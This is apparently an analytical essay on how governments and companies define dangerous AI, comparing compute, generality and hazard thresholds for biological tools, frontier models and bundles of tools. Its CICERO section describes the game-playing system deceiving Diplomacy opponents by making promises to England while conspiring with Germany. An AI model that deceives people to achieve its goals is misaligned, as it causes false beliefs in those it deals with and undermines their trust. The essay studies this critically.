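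Scientists already use biological tools in vaccine development and cancer research, but someone could use a few of them to make a disease more dangerous. Halstead writes that a biological tool might help an expert do something nobody can do yet, whereas the usual worry about chatbots is that they might help a novice do what experts can already do. He adds that most of the tools pose little risk and that novices are unlikely to be able to use them without help.

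The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls biological tools "narrow but highly capable". A protein model cannot summarize a report or write a program, so it would fail any reasonable test of generality. Halstead concludes that the EU AI Act does not cover such tools. Even the broadest of them do far fewer kinds of task than GPT-4, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses does not mention biological weapons. Peppin and colleagues (2025) point out, however, that the Act does refer to biological risks from general-purpose models. The Act therefore covers a biological hazard from a large language model but not the same hazard from a specialized tool.

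### How many tools cause concern

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a risk index of AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. The team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, selected 57 of the most advanced, and rated each on its potential for misuse and on its maturity and availability (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 received the highest rating, Red, and another 15 were Amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

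The team deliberately picked advanced tools, so the 23% rated Red (13 of 57) is not the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. If none of the other 1,074 tools deserved a Red rating, the share rated Red would be about 1.1%. The rating is also only a first screen, so it doesn't establish that a tool is dangerous. Zakaria recommends that evaluators urgently examine the priority tools in more depth.

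Few developers take precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some frontier language models (the most advanced ones). Only 3.2% of all these models have any documented safeguards. The figure is 95% for the frontier language models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, for the rest.

The 1.4% figure overstates the problem in one way, because many of these models do nothing dangerous and need no safeguards. It may also understate the problem, because it counts safeguards that may not work. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous sequences out of the training data but releases the model's weights, others may be able to train the missing ability back in. Regulators need to know what share of high-concern tools have effective safeguards, which neither study measures.

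### A lower compute threshold for biology

The revoked Executive Order 14110 contained one of the few rules aimed at dangerous narrow models. Its usual reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, but for a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This second threshold used the type of training data to indicate the hazard and compute to indicate the model's strength, so it could apply to a model that was not general and had not been tested for dangerous abilities.

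Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the order was in force, found one model above the lower threshold. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Halstead later counted three models above it, including Galactica, Meta's language model for science. Epoch AI thought Galactica probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was not biological. The two counts differ partly because Halstead and Epoch AI interpreted the word "primarily" differently.

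The word "primarily" also left a gap. Suppose a developer trains a language model on 10 trillion tokens with 10^25 FLOP and includes all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. At about 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, the proteins make up 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the data. The data is not primarily biological and the training compute is below 10^26 FLOP, so neither threshold applies. The model could still be better at biology than a smaller specialist model that the developer would have to report.

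Compute is also a weaker proxy in biology than in language. In Epoch AI's newer database, the training compute that developers report ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than compute does. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP is near the top of that range and catches the largest models, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

### The burden on science

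Rules for biological tools would mostly affect people trying to cure diseases. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, and a five-person research group cannot run a compliance department like OpenAI's. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that a recent RAND report recommends protecting the tools and datasets behind some of the most exciting medical advances. Halstead accepts that it will be difficult to reduce misuse without some interference with legitimate research.

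The evidence of danger is also limited. Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on language models and biological tools, found much of it speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from either. But the best tools have changed since that review, and a lack of good studies does not show that these systems are safe.

The objection is strong against a duty that covers every biological tool. A duty covering all 1,131 tools in the RAND search would include about 86 others for each of the 13 rated Red, compared with between three and four if it covered only the 57 advanced tools. The objection is much weaker against a review that takes little effort and is used to pick out a few tools for closer attention.

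Halstead proposes that governments carry out this review themselves by reading the published research on each tool. This would place almost no burden on developers. It would also avoid the risk that evaluators testing whether a tool can produce dangerous new knowledge could end up producing it themselves. RAND plans a similar effort, a public observatory that will track new tools and offer developers a calculator for assessing their own.

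Governments can also act at a later stage, without having to define dangerous AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, whichever program designed the sequence. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy from suppliers that screen. Halstead wants screening to be mandatory for everyone but warns that it must improve as design tools do. Relying on screening alone would be a mistake.

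### The Bletchley wording and later definitions

Governments recognized early that narrow systems could be dangerous. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration places the main risks at the "frontier" of AI, which includes highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

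This was broader than the host British government's own definition of frontier AI, which covered only general-purpose models, as quoted by Out-Law News. The added words are hard to apply because the declaration also requires frontier systems to match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, and it doesn't explain which models a protein-design model should be compared with. Nobody had to settle the question, since the declaration imposed no duties.

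Most later definitions have left narrow systems out again.

| Definition | Does it include narrow systems? |
|---|---|
| UK government, before the summit (2023) | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Yes, if they could cause harm |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by companies in Seoul (May 2024) | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | No |
| Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) | No, but they suggest extra thresholds |
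| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Left to federal agencies |
| World Internet Conference (November 2026) | Yes, in "specialized domains" |

The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which Brundage and colleagues quote, covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. A dangerous ability can therefore qualify a model as frontier, but only if the model is general-purpose.

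The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is closest to the Bletchley wording. It covers models at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains and sets no compute threshold. But it adds that such systems are typically built around a foundation model with broad abilities, so a pure protein model could qualify only because of the word "typically".

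The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Order 14409 directs federal agencies to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model" from its performance on classified tests of cyber capability. Companies may then volunteer to let the government examine the model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't define "covered frontier model", so agencies could include a specialized hacking program or require that a system be general. Secret tests are harder for developers to train for, but outsiders can't check whether they measure the right thing.

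Leaving narrow systems out of a definition is reasonable if another rule covers them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks biological tools, for example, will probably need different measures from frontier models. But if nobody writes the other rule, the exclusion leaves dangerous narrow systems uncovered.

### Hazard thresholds in company frameworks

Three leading AI companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds that each concern one dangerous ability. The table gives paraphrased examples from versions published or in force in 2025.

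| Framework | Biology | Cyberattacks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: can attack well-defended targets in new ways without human help | Removed in April 2025 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Significant help for people with basic technical training | No formal threshold | No formal threshold |
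| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Enough help for groups with modest resources to add severe harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Systematic and substantial changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

Each of these thresholds describes what people could do with the model's help, and none mentions breadth. Crossing a threshold triggers particular safeguards. OpenAI's High level requires safeguards before release, and its Critical level also requires them during development.

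Companies sometimes act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and similar weapons. This is sensible if failing to protect a dangerous model would do far more harm than applying the safeguards unnecessarily.

These frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them, so they don't cover a university laboratory with a risky protein model. The companies can also change the rules. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of risk, but the 2025 version dropped it. That version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but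 they still choose their own thresholds. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) criticizes the companies' frameworks for lacking common standards.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

A hazard-specific threshold led OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

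One ability was enough to trigger these restrictions. Nobody had to decide whether Astra was an AGI, a much harder question. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics did not affect the rating. If OpenAI had waited for agreement about AGI, the model could have reached the public without restrictions on its most dangerous ability.

But Astra is a very broad model, so a generality rule would have covered it too. The case shows that a hazard threshold can work without a definition of AGI, but it does not show that companies' frameworks cover narrow systems in practice. The threshold also depended on OpenAI's willingness to report an inconvenient result about its own product.

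### CICERO and the claim of learned deception

Meta's program CICERO raises the question of whether success at a game can itself be a sign of danger. CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises.

CICERO, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, uses a planning program to predict what the other players will do and choose its moves. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan, and filters remove nonsensical or unwise ones. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that CICERO's average score over 40 online games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It placed in the top 10% of participants who played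 more than one game, so it was very good but not superhuman.

Meta tried to make CICERO largely honest by training the language model on messages that matched what the players went on to do. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI deception* that CICERO learned to deceive anyway. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to help England defend that area. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that England was fooled.

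CICERO recalculates its plan before each message, so a promise it breaks may have matched its plan when it made the promise. That defence works for some of the examples, but it fits the North Sea case badly because the agreement with Germany came first. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on intention anyway, so CICERO counts as deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs that help it win.

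The evidence suggests that CICERO is not good at deception. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between CICERO and human players. CICERO usually outplayed the people, mainly through strategy, and had difficulty deceiving or persuading them. A related Meta program that sends no messages came first by Elo rating in a tournament with 62 people. CICERO's ranking is therefore a poor measure of its ability to manipulate people.

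Researchers could measure that power more directly by having the same program play many games under three conditions: with its normal messages, with only true messages, and with none. The value of lying would be

average score with normal messages − average score with only true messages.

If the scores were 26%, 25% and 22%, for example, communication would add four percentage points and lying only one of them.

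Even a large effect would be hard to interpret. Diplomacy players expect lies, which may make them harder to fool than the victim of a telephone scam. But CICERO can discuss only the game, not subjects such as a pensioner's savings. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold refers to high-stakes settings, which do not include a board game. Meta defended CICERO as purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy.

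Games are still relevant, because some tests of manipulation are games. Vanschoren mentions OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into handing over money. Such tests are at an early stage, and this one doesn't test manipulation of people. A result like CICERO's should not be enough to put a model over a manipulation threshold, but a developer who sees a model win by lying should test whether it can do the same outside the game.

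CICERO is also evidence that a developer who trains a system by rewarding winning and tries to add honesty may get one that misleads people. This matters more for a broad model than for CICERO, since a broad model can talk to people about anything.

### Requiring both conditions or either one

A rule that tests for breadth and hazard can apply to systems that meet both conditions or to systems that meet at least one. The general definition in Order 14110, which CNAS (2023) quotes, required both breadth and dangerous abilities. No narrow biological tool could meet that definition, so the separate 10^23 threshold was important.

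Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting their definition of frontier AI to use "multiple sufficient thresholds", one for general capability and the others each for a specific kind of risk. A system that crossed any of them could face an audit.

The choice between requiring both flags and requiring either one matters even for systems that are both broad and dangerous. Suppose the two tests each catch 90% of such systems and wrongly flag 5% of systems that are neither, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both flags catches 81% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 0.25% of the harmless ones. Requiring either flag catches 99% but wrongly flags 9.75%. The difference in detection is larger for a dangerous narrow system, because the breadth test should not flag it, and a rule that requires both flags would catch it only if that test made a mistake.

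Each hazard added to the list also increases false triggers. If each hazard test wrongly flags 2% of harmless systems, five independent tests together flag about 10% of them, and ten flag about 18%. A regulator should add a hazard only when it is serious enough to justify the extra false triggers.

Vanschoren's study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a dual-trigger framework for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. One trigger uses tests of general capability, and the other uses safety benchmarks for particular harms. He argues that capability alone doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous.

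Safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren recommends two stages:

1. Every general-purpose model takes fairly cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below the capability threshold and raises no red flags is normally exempt from further testing.
2. Models above the threshold, and models for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, take specific tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms.

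He recommends classifying models on a "combination" of the two triggers but does not state whether one is sufficient. His argument about less capable models suggests that it should be. The two stages would weaken this, however, because the first checks for signs of manipulation and loss of control but not for dangerous knowledge of biology. A modest language model with extra training in virology could fall below the capability threshold and show none of those signs. It would then not be given the biological tests unless its developer had built it for a sensitive field. Adding a few biology and cyber questions to the first stage would reduce this risk with little extra work.

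The proposal does not cover biological design models, because it concerns only models already in the general-purpose category. Many safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, would also be useless for them. A protein model that takes only amino acids as input cannot process such a request, so its failure to comply would not indicate how dangerous it is. Regulators would have to rely on expert reviews like RAND's for such tools.

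### Four rules applied to six systems

The table applies four rules to six systems. It assumes a regulator wants to catch dangerous systems of any breadth, as well as broad systems, because people may find unforeseen uses for them. The compute rule catches any system trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The generality rule catches systems that are competent at a wide range of tasks, and the hazard rule catches those that give serious help with a listed harm. The combined rule catches systems that meet either the generality or the hazard condition. "Exempt" and "caught" mean the rule gives the right result.

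| System | Should a rule catch it? | Compute | Generality | Hazard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AlphaZero | No | False trigger (Go version) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| CICERO | Disputed | Possible miss | Possible miss | Disputed | Disputed |
| Biological design model of high concern | Yes | Miss | Miss | Caught | Caught |
| Small but broad language model | Yes | Miss | Caught | Miss | Caught |
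| Bundle of harmless narrow tools | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Exempt | Disputed |

The chess engine resembles Deep Blue, which used almost no training compute, so all of the rules clearly exclude it. The Commission's test for general-purpose models also excludes a chess-playing model trained with far more compute.

AlphaZero's result under the compute rule depends on the game. For Go, it played about 140 million training games. With 200 moves a game, 800 lines of play per move and roughly 1.7 × 10^10 operations for each line, self-play took

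(1.4 × 10^8) × 200 × 800 × (1.7 × 10^10) ≈ 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Chess needed fewer and shorter games on a smaller board, and the same calculation gives only about 10^22 operations. A compute rule that counts self-play would therefore cover the Go system but not the chess system.

CICERO almost certainly falls below the compute threshold. Its language model has 2.7 billion parameters and would have needed about 6 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, far more than developers normally used for a model of that size in 2022. It also fails the generality test because it can only play Diplomacy. These results would be errors only if CICERO were a dangerous manipulator, which on present evidence it probably isn't. A hazard rule would therefore produce a false trigger if it caught CICERO for its ranking alone, but not if it used CICERO's record as a reason for further tests.

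The biological model in the table has a Red rating and took 10^22 FLOP to train. A larger biological model, such as xTrimoPGLM-100B, would exceed the compute threshold because of its size rather than its danger. The hazard rule covers the smaller model only if the assessment works for a system that cannot answer questions in English.

The small language model resembles Phi-3-mini, which is slightly below the compute threshold. The hazard rule exempts it, which is correct if the regulator cares only about known harms and the model doesn't help with any. The exemption counts as a miss here because the regulator also wants to know about models with unforeseen uses.

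The bundle consists of 20 specialist tools, each trained with 10^22 FLOP. Neither the compute rule nor the generality rule can apply to it unless the tools count as one system.

The combined rule makes no clear mistake in the table, but the table covers only a small selection of six cases. The rule also depends on a correct list of hazards, and it would miss a narrow system whose danger nobody had thought to list. It would catch more systems than the other rules, but it would also require more tests.

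If a risky biological model replaced one of the harmless tools in the bundle, the hazard rule should catch the bundle, whether or not it is general. Adding a capable language model could make the bundle more dangerous still. Halstead expects that general systems may eventually let novices use biological tools by choosing the right one, running it and explaining the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines such combinations of general agents and specialized tools. A language model might be too weak at biology to cross a hazard threshold, and a biological tool might be too hard for a novice to use. Evaluators who tested them separately could clear both, so they should also test the two together.
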